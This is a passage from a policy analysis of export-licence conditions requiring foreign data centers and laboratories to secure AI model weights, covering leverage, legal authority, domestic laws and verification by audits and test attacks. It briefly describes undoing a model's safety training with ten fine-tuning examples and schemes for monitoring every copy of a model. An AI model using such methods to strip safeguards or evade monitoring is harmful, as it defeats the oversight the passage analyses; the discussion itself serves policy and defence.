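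The same arithmetic supports the recipients' objection. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10 percent at the laboratory's own premises and 2 percent at its only foreign host, for a total of about 12 percent. Halving the host's risk lowers the total to about 11 percent, while halving the laboratory's lowers it to about 7 percent. If the exporting state is serious about theft, it should hold every copy of a model to the same security level, wherever the copy is. For American sites, that would require a domestic law or a binding promise from the laboratories. The objection is strongest at Sites B and C, where the national laboratory would have to guard its own property better than American companies guard theirs.

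Recipients can also object that they cannot yet meet the higher levels. Laboratories that train models are years away from SL5, even on the SL5 Task Force's own timetable. Requiring SL5 at Sites B and C today would amount to refusing the chips, and a state that wants to refuse should say so before the company pays for a building. Many operators would struggle to meet even SL3.

Phasing in the requirements would resolve most of this objection. The licence could require SL3 within a year or two and SL4 later, and at the start insist only on features that the owner can't add afterwards, such as shielding and suitable chips. The recipient would still be promising to reach a level that nobody has yet fully defined, without knowing what it will cost. The exporting state could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing to fix the list of later measures at a set date and letting the recipient give up the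 most capable models if it finds the list too expensive.

The most common objection is that costly conditions will drive buyers to China for chips or models. On chips, Egan replied in July 2025 that Chinese suppliers could not meet the Gulf states' needs in the near term because they were struggling to meet demand at home. She cited estimates that China was at least four years behind in hardware. Her reply is good for as long as the shortage lasts, and she wants Washington to keep checking whether it does. The exporting state will lose this bargaining power when the shortage ends, which is a reason to settle standards early.

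Buyers already have an alternative to American models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. British and American government testers ran it against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off some safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability. Many buyers don't need the best model, though those who want it would notice the difference.

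Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that the events of June 2026 showed other countries that the United States can withdraw access to a model within days. A government that remembers this may choose an open model even if the closed one is better and the security terms are mild. Among other things, they advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, and the exporting state could offer such a guarantee in return for good security. It would then have to give up the right to cut off a customer for any reason other than a breach of the security terms.

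Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more broadly that restrictions without supervised alternatives push users towards smuggled chips, informal channels and suppliers outside Western rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up. But buyers in China had no easy lawful way to get those chips, while a recipient under a weight-security condition can get them by meeting a standard. Gomes expects that supervised alternatives, such as monitored cloud services with subsidized access, would keep more users within reach of auditors.

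The substitution objection is stronger as a point about trade than as a point about theft. If the operator of Site A replaces the American model with Kimi K3, the site no longer holds secret weights, so the danger that the condition addressed is gone. The United States loses revenue and influence, and it may even have supplied the chips. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Executive Order 14320, warned of this in a passage that AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* quotes. The loss would be greater at Sites B and C. A national laboratory that moved to Chinese chips could train a powerful model under no American security terms.

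### Leverage before and after delivery

Because a penalty cannot recover stolen weights, it can only persuade a recipient to be careful beforehand and, at best, limit further losses. Its force depends on what the recipient still wants from the exporting state.

Delivering chips in stages lets the exporter punish a security violation by withholding the remaining batches. Suppose a recipient could save $50 million by skipping security measures, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding out. To deter this, the penalty must cost the recipient more than $250 million, because it would be imposed only one time in five. If the chips come in four batches, each worth $100 million in profit to the recipient, the threat to stop deliveries works while three or four batches are outstanding. Once two have arrived, only $200 million is at stake and cheating becomes profitable. If inspectors had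 a 60 percent chance of finding out, the penalty would need to exceed only about $83 million, and the threat would work until the last batch shipped. In this invented example, better inspection makes up for having fewer deliveries left to withhold.

After the last batch is delivered, the threat of withholding chips has no force until the recipient needs newer ones. AI chips become outdated quickly, so a company that wants to stay competitive will need new ones within a few years, but a national laboratory that needed one large cluster for one model may not.

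The United Arab Emirates shows how an exporting state can also waste its leverage. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for the Emirati group G42, which had earlier sought 100,000 a year, with security conditions attached. By July 2026, only a "first batch" had reached the company, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). With chips still to deliver, the department was in principle ideally placed to insist on good security, but it had reportedly been using the approvals to press the UAE on its investment pledges as well. A recipient that expects to get chips by investing has less reason to worry about audits.

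On July 14, 2026, the department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, which freed it from chip licence requirements. Just Security points out that G42 can now buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the earlier security conditions, and that the US government has less visibility and legal authority to protect weights there. Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers had also depended on those licences. The November 2026 rule restored a limit on remote use, but not the duty to keep weights safe. Emirati officials have reportedly promised to turn G42 into a company with mostly American owners, which would give Washington another way to supervise it. Until then, the remaining threat is that a future administration might bring the licences back.

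BIS can suspend or revoke a licence that is still in force, which stops further shipments at once but leaves the delivered chips running. A recipient that ignores the terms can still face penalties, but officials first have to find out about the breach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judged that the conditions on Nvidia H200 sales to China would be hard to audit and enforce once the chips had arrived. A data center in a friendly country should be easier to inspect, though its government may resent the request.

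BIS has one way to impose new duties on chips that have already left the United States. It could extend the approach of its November 2026 rule on remote customers to any site that runs a closed frontier model on US chips without meeting a stated standard. Operators with American suppliers or customers would have reason to obey such a rule. It would also be the broadest claim yet that the seller of a machine may decide how its owner secures the data on it.

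At Site A, the US laboratory may have the strongest leverage. If the weights are encrypted and the chips need a key from the laboratory to read them, the laboratory can stop the model by withholding the key. The threat is credible because the laboratory can act in minutes and would lose only the revenue from one site. Customers who depend on the service would also suffer, which is a reason to reserve this power for serious breaches. Withholding the key would not stop a thief from using a copy that is already decrypted. It also gives the US laboratory no control over the national laboratory's weights at Sites B and C, unless the national laboratory lets foreigners hold the key to its own model, which few governments would allow.

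The harshest penalty is blacklisting. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a licence for most or all US items, and it usually refuses those licences. Listing the hypothetical data-center company would cut off new chips, spare parts and much of its software, and frighten its banks and customers, so the threat stays credible after delivery. The threat is much less credible against the national laboratory of a friendly country. Washington would be penalizing an ally's scientists like smugglers because someone had stolen from them, and the ally's government would respond in other parts of the relationship.

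All these threats depend on BIS learning about a breach, and the agency has few people to find one. The American Security Project reports that BIS suffered layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025, after years of complaints that it was underfunded. Egan found that its licensing workload had doubled in a decade while staff still used computer systems from the early 2000s. Lawmakers have not always decided what happens after a breach is found, either. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), noted that the draft Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, did not specify what would happen to users who falsified the tracking signals.

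The recipient will usually be the first to learn of a theft, and a heavy penalty for being robbed gives it a strong reason to keep quiet. The exporting state needs to know quickly, since the laboratory may be able to warn others or change its defences while the thief is still at work. A licence could therefore punish neglected duties and concealment but not the theft itself. For example, a recipient could keep its place in the delivery queue if it reported a break-in within three days and opened its records, but lose it if it hid the break-in for a month.

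## What the condition reaches inside a data center or laboratory

The level, timetable and penalty of a weight-security condition may fill only a few pages of a licence. Technicians and researchers then have to work under its terms every day, and those terms decide who holds a key, which cables may leave the building and whom the company may hire. Some of the terms amount to ordinary care for someone else's property. Others come close to a foreign government managing a laboratory. Three questions help to tell them apart:

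- Does the duty protect an item that the exporting state controls?
- Would a narrower duty protect that item just as well?
- Does the duty still bind the recipient when the only weights on site are the recipient's own?

A licence duty is close to a diversion condition if it protects an exported item, goes no further than necessary, and ends when the item is gone. If it protects nothing the state exported, it is a conduct condition, regardless of its label in the licence.

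The United States exported the chips at all three hypothetical sites. Site A also holds the US laboratory's model, which remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because it is American, even though BIS no longer has a special licence requirement for weights.

The weights at Sites B and C are foreign-made. The January 2025 rule had a provision covering the largest closed models trained abroad on US chips, but Holland & Knight report that BIS removed it in November 2026 along with the control category. The chips are now the only American item at those two sites.

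### Eight duties in daily work

**Encrypted storage** changes daily work very little. When engineers restart a model, they request a key from a separate system, and somebody has to be on call to release it. At Site A, the duty to encrypt protects the US laboratory's model and is about as narrow as a duty can be, provided it covers only that laboratory's files. At Sites B and C, it protects the national laboratory's own property, which the laboratory would probably encrypt anyway. Few recipients would object to this duty unless the licence also specified who must hold the key.

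**Access lists and logs** are a bigger change for researchers than for technicians. At Site A, the operator's staff replace disks and fans and never need to open the weights file, so the list of people allowed to open it can be very short. Researchers at Sites B and C work with weights all day. Someone who used to copy a checkpoint (a saved version of a partly trained model) to test an idea would now have to file a request and wait for approval. Anyone reading the log could also see who is working on what in another country's national laboratory. A narrower duty would let the laboratory keep the log and give Washington no right to read the names.

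**Staff vetting and nationality limits** have a long history in export law. When a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where the employee most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. American employers in some industries are used to asking about citizenship and residency. The narrow version at Site A would cover only people who could obtain the key or who work unescorted near the running machines. At Sites B and C, a nationality limit would exclude scientists from a project that their own government pays for, and it might break local employment law. Vetting is easier to justify there if it covers only people who could carry chips out of the building.

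**Isolated networks** allow no web browser, outside email or remote login on the machines that hold weights. Staff inspect software updates and bring them in by hand, and engineers have to come in to fix faults they could otherwise have fixed from home. Site A cannot cut itself off from its customers, so the workable duty there is to separate the connection that administrators use from the one that carries customers' questions. Sites B and C could isolate their training machines completely, but this would cut researchers off from online tools and colleagues elsewhere. Isolation does little for the chips themselves, although ordinary export controls already cover some connections between sites. The November 2026 rule on remote computing counts separate data centers together if, in WilmerHale's description, they share workloads "as a unified whole", so linking Sites B and C could push their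 combined service to Chinese customers over the licensing threshold.

**Limits on outgoing traffic** slow legitimate work as well as theft. A researcher at Site B sending 50 gigabytes of results to a university over a 1-megabit-per-second link would wait more than four and a half days, and every other transfer would queue behind it. A narrower duty would cap only the machines that hold weights, leave a faster, separate link for everything else, and require inspecting any traffic between the two. That works well at Site A. At Sites B and C, the laboratory might also want to share its own model's weights with a partner, which would require an exception.

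A requirement to use **approved suppliers** mostly affects the purchasing department, which can no longer buy the cheapest switch or camera, and technicians, who wait weeks for an approved spare part. This requirement is the easiest to defend at all three sites, because a compromised component could give an intruder control of the exported chips as well as access to the weights. But a list of approved suppliers can also serve trade policy, and a foreign company will suspect this if every supplier on it is American. Banning specific suppliers instead, and only for equipment connected to the AI machines, would remove most of that suspicion.

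**Incident reports** require staff to decide quickly whether an odd login was a theft and then to tell a foreign government. The duty is easy to justify at Site A, because the US laboratory would want to know about any break-in there. It is harder to justify at Site C, where the national laboratory would be telling Washington that someone had stolen its country's secrets, perhaps before its own ministers had decided how to respond. But the data-center company runs all three sites, and an intruder who got into its systems at Site C might use the same method at Site A. The narrow duty would therefore fall on the company, which would report how the intruder got in without disclosing what the laboratory had lost.

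**Restrictions on publishing weights** would hardly matter at Site A. The host has no right to publish the US laboratory's model, so the licence would only repeat the hosting contract. At Sites B and C, they would forbid the national laboratory to publish its own weights without making the chips any safer.

### The narrow view

On the narrow view, a weight-security condition applies ordinary export practice to a very large file. Export officials and companies already use technology control plans, which set out how an organization will keep controlled technology from people who have no licence to receive it. American companies and universities often write one when a foreign engineer joins a project, and BIS can make it a condition of the engineer's licence. BIS guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.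 For a controlled laser design, a company might keep the drawings in a locked room and a password-protected folder, list the people who may see them and have each one sign a briefing. The plan would not affect work elsewhere in the factory.

Most of the duties at Site A have a counterpart in such a plan. Exporters already have to look into the operations of foreign data centers. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip seller has to obtain records of a data center's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a barred use, according to Holland & Knight. The seller also has to warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A few questions about keys and doors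 would add modestly to that paperwork.

The comparison with customer checks is weaker at Sites B and C. Customer checks cover who uses chips that the United States exported, and a technology control plan protects technology that came from the exporter. The national laboratory's weights are neither exported chips nor technology from the exporter.

### When an encrypted file is not an export

Section 734.18 of the EAR suggests how narrow a condition could be. BIS added this provision in 2016 so that companies could use cloud storage abroad without asking for a licence each time. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a law firm's guide, sending, taking or storing controlled technology or source code abroad does not count as an export if it meets four conditions:

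- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it, so nobody between the sender and the intended recipient can read it.
- The encryption meets the US federal standard FIPS 140-2 or a successor, with sound management of the keys, or is at least as effective.
- The owner does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo.

Under section 734.19, the export happens only when the owner gives a person abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read the material, such as a password, a key or the location of a file. A US company can therefore back up its email on a foreign server without checking whether any message contains controlled technology.

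BIS classed model weights as technology in January 2025, so the same reasoning would probably have let a US laboratory keep an encrypted copy of its model on the disks at Site A without a licence, as long as nobody there received the key. Now that the special control on weights is gone, few laboratories need the exemption for that purpose, but its logic is still useful for drafting a condition. If the file is unreadable without the key, the exporting state can concentrate on the key and has much less reason to care who has physical access to the site.

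Chips ordinarily have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, but the provision covers sending, taking and storing and does not mention computing. Confidential computing helps protect the weights while they are in use, but existing chips do not yet protect them well enough against someone who can open the machine. The provision determines when a company needs a licence and does not test whether a spy could steal the key.

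Many of the other duties at Site A, such as guards, vetted technicians and traffic limits, exist because the weights are readable somewhere inside the building while the model runs. A well-drafted licence could explain this and relax those duties once the chips can prevent the operator from reading the weights. That would give the operator a reason to buy better chips and show the host government that the United States had no separate interest in the operator's hiring.

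### The broad view and the containment argument

On the broad view, a weight-security condition regulates foreign AI work, whatever the condition's purpose. Supporters of this view tend to start with Sites B and C, where the duties together would determine whom the national laboratory hires, how its researchers get software, how they share results and what they may publish. The laboratory may create the weights years after the chips arrive, so the licence would govern research that nobody had planned when the United States approved the sale.

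Work on AI treaties gives this view some support. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement about AI. Some agreements would concern how a finished model is used, for example whether it helps to make weapons or whether a required safety filter runs alongside it. An inspector could confirm compliance with these agreements only by knowing of every running copy of the model, and only if each copy had the required oversight in place.

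A single unknown copy defeats the check, because its holder can run it without the filter and nobody will see. Scher and Thiergart consider several ways to account for every copy:

- Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, but the chips might not be secure enough.
- A monitored center could run one small part of the model, such as one layer, while other data centers did the rest. Every copy would then depend on the center, unless someone managed to reproduce the missing part. The paper presents this as speculation.
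- Governments could put restrictions on nearly all the world's AI chips, but a few chips outside the system could still run an unapproved copy.

They think the most promising approach is the simpler one of keeping the weights in a few monitored places, with security strong enough to stop insiders. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years.

Under the containment argument, weight security should not only keep the model from a barred country but also make it possible to supervise the people who are allowed to have it. The argument treats the developer and its government as possible cheats, since the paper calls for security that holds even against "subversion by the AI developer". A licence written on that basis for Sites B and C would have to secure the national laboratory's model against the laboratory itself.

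The argument could affect where a laboratory puts its machines. Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centers away from military installations and other computing, so that inspectors do not see unrelated secrets. To follow this advice, a national laboratory that shares a building with its country's defence researchers would have to move either its machines or the researchers.

Scher and Thiergart were writing about agreements that both sides had accepted, backed by strong political will, and they wanted each side to monitor the other. An export licence has neither feature. They also note that such agreements may be unnecessary if export controls and strong weight security preserve the American lead, because the United States could then regulate frontier development at home. That argument supports guarding American models, but it gives no obvious reason to supervise a friendly country's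 laboratory that is well behind the frontier.

It can be hard to tell from a licence's text whether it aims to prevent theft or to exert control, because a limit on the number of places that may hold a model serves both aims. The terms for insiders make this clearer. The aim is to prevent theft if they guard against employees acting without the laboratory's permission, but it is control if the laboratory's own director needs a foreign inspector's approval to move the weights.

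### The open-weight problem

The January 2025 security terms exempted published weights, and a similar condition would naturally do the same. But the exemption lets a developer end its duty to secure the weights at any time by publishing them.

Suppose the security measures at Sites B and C cost the national laboratory $30 million a year, and keeping the model secret is worth $20 million a year to it. The laboratory would be $10 million a year better off if it published the model. A company that earns billions from a closed model would never do this. The exemption gives developers a reason to publish, however dangerous the model is, if secrecy is worth less to them than the security costs. A public laboratory that sells nothing is an obvious example of such a developer.

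An exporting state could close the gap by forbidding publication. The condition would then restrict the release of the recipient's own weights and protect no exported item, which puts it at the conduct end of the scale. A softer rule, such as requiring 60 days' notice before publication, would give defenders time to prepare, but the laboratory could still end its duty by publishing after the 60 days. If the state could refuse permission during that period, the rule would in effect be a ban.

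The state could also limit the rule to models more capable than the best published one, since publishing a weaker model gives a barred country little that it could not already download. This is probably the narrowest useful rule on release. It would rarely affect laboratories some distance behind the frontier, but it would restrict the most successful foreign developers, whose governments would object most strongly.

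Gomes gives a reason to consider the harm to third countries as well. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with AI chips. The United States and China together have 49 such regions, and the rest of the world has 52. Countries without the hardware to train a model can download a smaller published one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. A ban at Sites B and C would deprive them of a model that the United States had no part in designing.

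Publishing model weights also creates a safety risk. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, so keeping weights secret does not by itself prevent this. But the developer of a closed model can at least watch for such attempts and close the accounts responsible.

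In its November 2026 rule, BIS said that its control on remote computing can apply when a data center serves a customer from an unrestricted country and that customer provides AI models to a company based in China or another barred country. If the national laboratory licensed its closed model to a Chinese firm, the rule might well apply. Read literally, the rule could also cover weights that anyone in China can download, which would be surprising because the EAR generally do not apply to published technology and software. A laboratory that rents many chips and plans to publish its weights would still be wise to ask BIS.

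### Domestic laws on weight security

A legislature can directly require developers to protect their weights, without making it a condition of export. The European Union, California and New York have all done this to some degree.

| Law | Who has to comply | Duty on weights | Reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU; signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's security duty is not | Signatories name the attackers they aim to stop, including insiders, keep a register of where the weights are and encrypt them in storage | Within five days for signatories |
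| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar large developers | A similar published framework | Incidents covered by the Act within 72 hours |

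All three laws are conduct regulation. They apply to a developer because of what it develops and where it does business, regardless of who made its chips. They would therefore fail the three questions that test whether a duty belongs in an export licence. Their authority comes from a legislature that also regulates its own country's or state's companies in the same way.

The EU's duty comes closest to a weight-security condition. Under its code, the developer should first name the attackers and then choose measures to stop them, which resembles the approach RAND wanted governments to take. As Gomes notes, the AI Act presumes that a model has the most serious capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS used in 2025.

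California and New York mainly require developers to publish their plans and follow them. California's reporting duty would not cover a theft in which a foreign intelligence service copied a model without visibly hurting anyone. An export condition is likely to be stricter, because it is meant to prevent quiet theft by states.

The EU code has the open-weight problem as well. Its security commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights, and it does not cover models less capable than the best model with published weights. But the AI Act also requires developers to assess and reduce a model's most serious risks, and those duties continue after publication. European law can therefore address release through rules written for that purpose, without stretching a security duty.

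These laws also suggest a narrower arrangement for Sites B and C. If the host country had a similar law with a comparable standard, the United States could accept compliance with that law under the chip licence and set separate terms only for the US laboratory's model at Site A. The national laboratory would then answer to its own government for its weights. This would work only if the host country enforced its law against a laboratory it owns.

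### Does US export law reach computing services?

For a new shipment, the legal basis for a weight-security condition is fairly simple. If the chips need a licence, BIS can refuse it, so it can also grant it with conditions. Some buyers who needed no licence in the summer of 2026 need one again, because according to Holland & Knight the November rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates unless everyone in the transaction has prior approval. Lawyers disagree about what BIS can do when nothing crosses a border and a company abroad merely runs computers for somebody else.

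For years BIS said it could do very little about what happens inside a data center. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In 2011 it added that the provider does not need deemed export licences for foreign technicians who can see controlled data that customers keep on its systems. In 2014 it found that letting customers use software online without downloading it is not an export either. Latham & Watkins point out that these opinions depended on particular facts and were never a complete set of rules.

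BIS took a different position in November 2026. It described its control on remote computing as "a logical extension of existing controls", reasoning that a Chinese company barred from receiving advanced chips should not be able to use them remotely either. The rule regulates the chips by treating a change in their use as a transfer. On this reading, BIS still does not regulate services, though the effect may be much the same for a company that needs permission before taking on a customer.

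BIS also claimed that part of this was already law. An October 2023 rule had restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese company that uses more than half of a foreign data center's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban on a business that had appeared legal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) is more cautious, finding that the rule narrows the older opinions considerably without fully overturning them.

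The critics' best evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access is the Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS express power over foreign persons' remote access to controlled items. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on American chips. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. This evidence does not prove that BIS lacks the power, because agencies sometimes support bills that confirm powers they believe they already have, and a senator's description of the law does not bind a court.

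A court may never decide the question, because the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, exempts most of the agency's actions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. Companies that depend on American chips also have good reason to comply before objecting.

The dispute matters for weight security once chips have been delivered without security terms. If BIS extended its November rule to poorly protected sites that run closed frontier models, it would take the same reading of "transfer" a step further, because the extension would depend on how well the operator protects its building and network rather than on who gets the computing power.

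The bill would help BIS only a little. It defines remote access to include access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so a lawyer might argue, at a stretch, that a careless host gives a foreign hacker negligent access. Even then, the hacker would have to reach an item that the regulations cover. The US laboratory's weights at Site A would probably qualify, but the national laboratory's weights would not unless BIS again claimed jurisdiction over models trained abroad on American chips.

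A recipient state can object to all this without disputing American law. Its courts, employment rules and security services govern what happens on its territory, and it did not agree to share that authority when one of its companies bought computers. Its scientists might need a foreign official's approval to publish, or a foreign agency might learn of a theft from its national laboratory before its own parliament does. US partners, allies and industry protested before the decision to abandon the January 2025 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives recipient governments a further reason for unease by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. Washington can correctly reply that nobody has to buy American chips, but this is unpersuasive to a country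 with no comparable supplier. The objection is much weaker at Site A, where the state would be defending its company's freedom to be careless with someone else's model. At Sites B and C, a treaty or the recipient state's own law would meet the objection better than any wording in a licence.

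## Checking by audit, inspection and test attack

Whether a security duty comes from a chip licence, a treaty or the host country's own law, someone has to check that the recipient is meeting it. The exporting state can accept a signed statement, have an auditor read the company's documents, send inspectors to the building, or hire a team to attempt a theft. The table applies these methods to Site A, where a foreign operator hosts a US laboratory's closed model.

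| Method | Who goes in | What they see | Who gets the result | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Nobody from outside | Nothing | The exporting state gets a signed statement | A named person is answerable for the claim |
| Document audit | An auditor, often only as far as a meeting room | Policies, network diagrams, staff lists, logs | The operator gets the findings, the state a summary | The operator planned the measures and its records fit them |
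| Site inspection | Inspectors with an escort | Doors, cables, racks, guards, staff at work | The operator and the state | The measures existed on the day of the visit |
| Test attack | Hired attackers, known to a few managers | Whatever they can reach | The operator learns the route, the state the outcome | A way in exists, if the team finds one |

The methods are easiest to compare when they check the same requirement, such as the limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Under self-certification, the operator's security chief signs a statement that the limit is in place. An auditor asks for the network settings and the record of changes to them, and may notice that someone raised the limit and never lowered it. An inspector follows the cables from the racks to the wall and may find one that is missing from the network diagram. A test team starts with an ordinary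 technician's account and tries to send a file as large as the model to its own computer outside the building.

Before a test attack, the operator and the testers agree in writing which systems are off limits, how long the attempt may last and when to stop. Only a few managers know the dates, so guards and network staff react as they would to a real thief. The testers try to steal a dummy file of random numbers, so no real weights leave the site. Afterwards they show the operator every step they took, the operator closes the route, and the testers try again. At Site A, the US laboratory would also have to consent, because its customers' traffic runs on the same machines.

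If the testers get the file out, a thief could have done the same. If they fail, the operator knows only that this team could not do it in the time allowed. Four people working for six weeks put in 24 person-weeks. The SL5 draft describes a top-priority state operation as having 1,000 experts, who would put in about 100,000 person-weeks over two years. A commissioned test is therefore useful evidence of protection against criminals and insiders, but very weak evidence of protection against the most capable states. It can still find weaknesses that documents don't show. For example, testers got into Anthropic's messaging system through outside suppliers' products, a route that an audit of Anthropic's own paperwork might well have missed.

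### Self-certification by US defense contractors

The US Defense Department has relied for years on contractors' signed statements, and its inspector general, an internal watchdog, has checked some of them. Since October 2016, companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defense information under the department's contracts have had to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. A company that bids for a contract attests that it complies or will comply.

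For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen were not relevant, for example because they kept controlled unclassified information on government systems. The auditors found deficiencies at all of the other nine, including weak passwords, unpatched software flaws, unprotected removable disks and poor oversight of outside firms that ran network defenses. The contracting offices had no process for verifying security and did not always know which contractors held the information. In one case, classified material stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible defense agency acted promptly.

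The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits of 29 contractors, published from 2018 to 2023. In four of the five, auditors found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which is only an SL1 measure on RAND's scale. In October 2023, 24 of the audits' 116 recommendations were still open, some after four years.

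These figures cannot give a failure rate for all contractors, because the 2019 sample was not statistical and 29 companies are a tiny share of the total. But the companies were contractually required to meet the standard, and the weaknesses were basic enough that a competent visitor would have noticed them. In its 2022 audit of research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that such problems could remain undetected on existing contracts unless someone had a framework for assessing them.

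Signing a security statement makes lying in it riskier. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lied about its security can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty of up to $27,018 per claim, and private citizens, including employees, can sue on the government's behalf. As of October 2023, the inspector general had helped with five such investigations, all still under way. The Act would not normally cover a foreign data center that only buys chips, because it claims no money from the US government. Making a false statement to BIS violates the export regulations, but a company with no American office or assets is harder to penalize.

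### Outside assessors

The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for verifying that contractors meet the standard. A government center had already assessed some contractors, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), and the new program extended outside checks to many more. At the middle of its three levels, contractors that need an outside assessment have one every three years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*. The results go into a government system, and the contractor affirms each year that it still complies. At the top level, government assessors conduct the assessment and check 24 further requirements.

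The main phase of outside assessment was due to begin on November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon paused it in July because of the burden on small contractors, as Singsit (2026) reported in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs. Assessors were also scarce. In May there were around 100 assessor organizations, and experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands, according to Host (2026) in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*. A September memo told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessors and keep self-assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

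Nobody therefore knows yet how much mandatory certification would have improved on the record of self-certification. According to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, about 78 percent of the contractors surveyed were still working towards certification or already had it, and about 22 percent had delayed or slowed down. The firm behind the survey, Redspin, sells certification assessments, and the companies that responded are probably keener on certification than most.

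Cost would be a smaller obstacle for AI data centers. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 750 H100s cost $22.5 million, so a $200,000 assessment would add less than 1 percent. Far fewer sites would need an assessment, since only some data centers hold valuable closed weights. Qualified assessors would be scarce, because they would have to understand AI chips and their networks and be acceptable to two governments.

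FedRAMP, the US approval program for cloud services, has used outside assessors since 2012. In its traditional process, the cloud company hires an accredited assessor, who writes a test plan, reads the company's documents, interviews its staff and tests the controls on the working system. The assessor also stages a test attack, which includes trying to cross from one customer's area into another's. The assessor's report lists each weakness and its severity, and the company adds a repair schedule.

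A federal agency then reads the file and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk, so a system can be approved even if the assessor found weaknesses. Afterwards the company submits scans for software flaws every month, and the assessor checks part of the system each year, covering every control at least once in three years. An exporting state that copied this process would need officials who can judge which weaknesses matter for weights. They might accept an unlocked cabinet of spare cables, but they would have to reject an unmonitored connection to the machines that run the model.

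The company also chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason not to be too strict. The threat of losing accreditation limits this problem. An export licence could reduce it further by having the recipient pay a fee and the two governments choose the assessor together.

### What a sample can show

Assessors rarely have time to check everything, so they often test a sample. Suppose Site A has to maintain 200 controls and 10 of them are failing. An assessor who picks 30 at random misses all 10 failures only if they are all among the 170 controls not picked. The chance of that is 170/200 × 169/199 × 168/198 and so on for ten factors, or about 19 percent, so the assessor has about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

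| Controls checked at random | Chance of finding a failure if 10 of 200 are failing | Chance if only 1 is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 5% |
| 30 | 81% | 15% |
| 60 | 97% | 30% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is good at finding widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single weakness, which may be all a thief needs. An assessor should therefore always check the few controls that protect weights most directly, such as access to the keys, and sample the rest. The figures also assume that the assessor recognizes every failure in the sample. If the assessor recognizes only 70 percent of them, the chance of finding at least one of the ten drops from 81 percent to about two-thirds.

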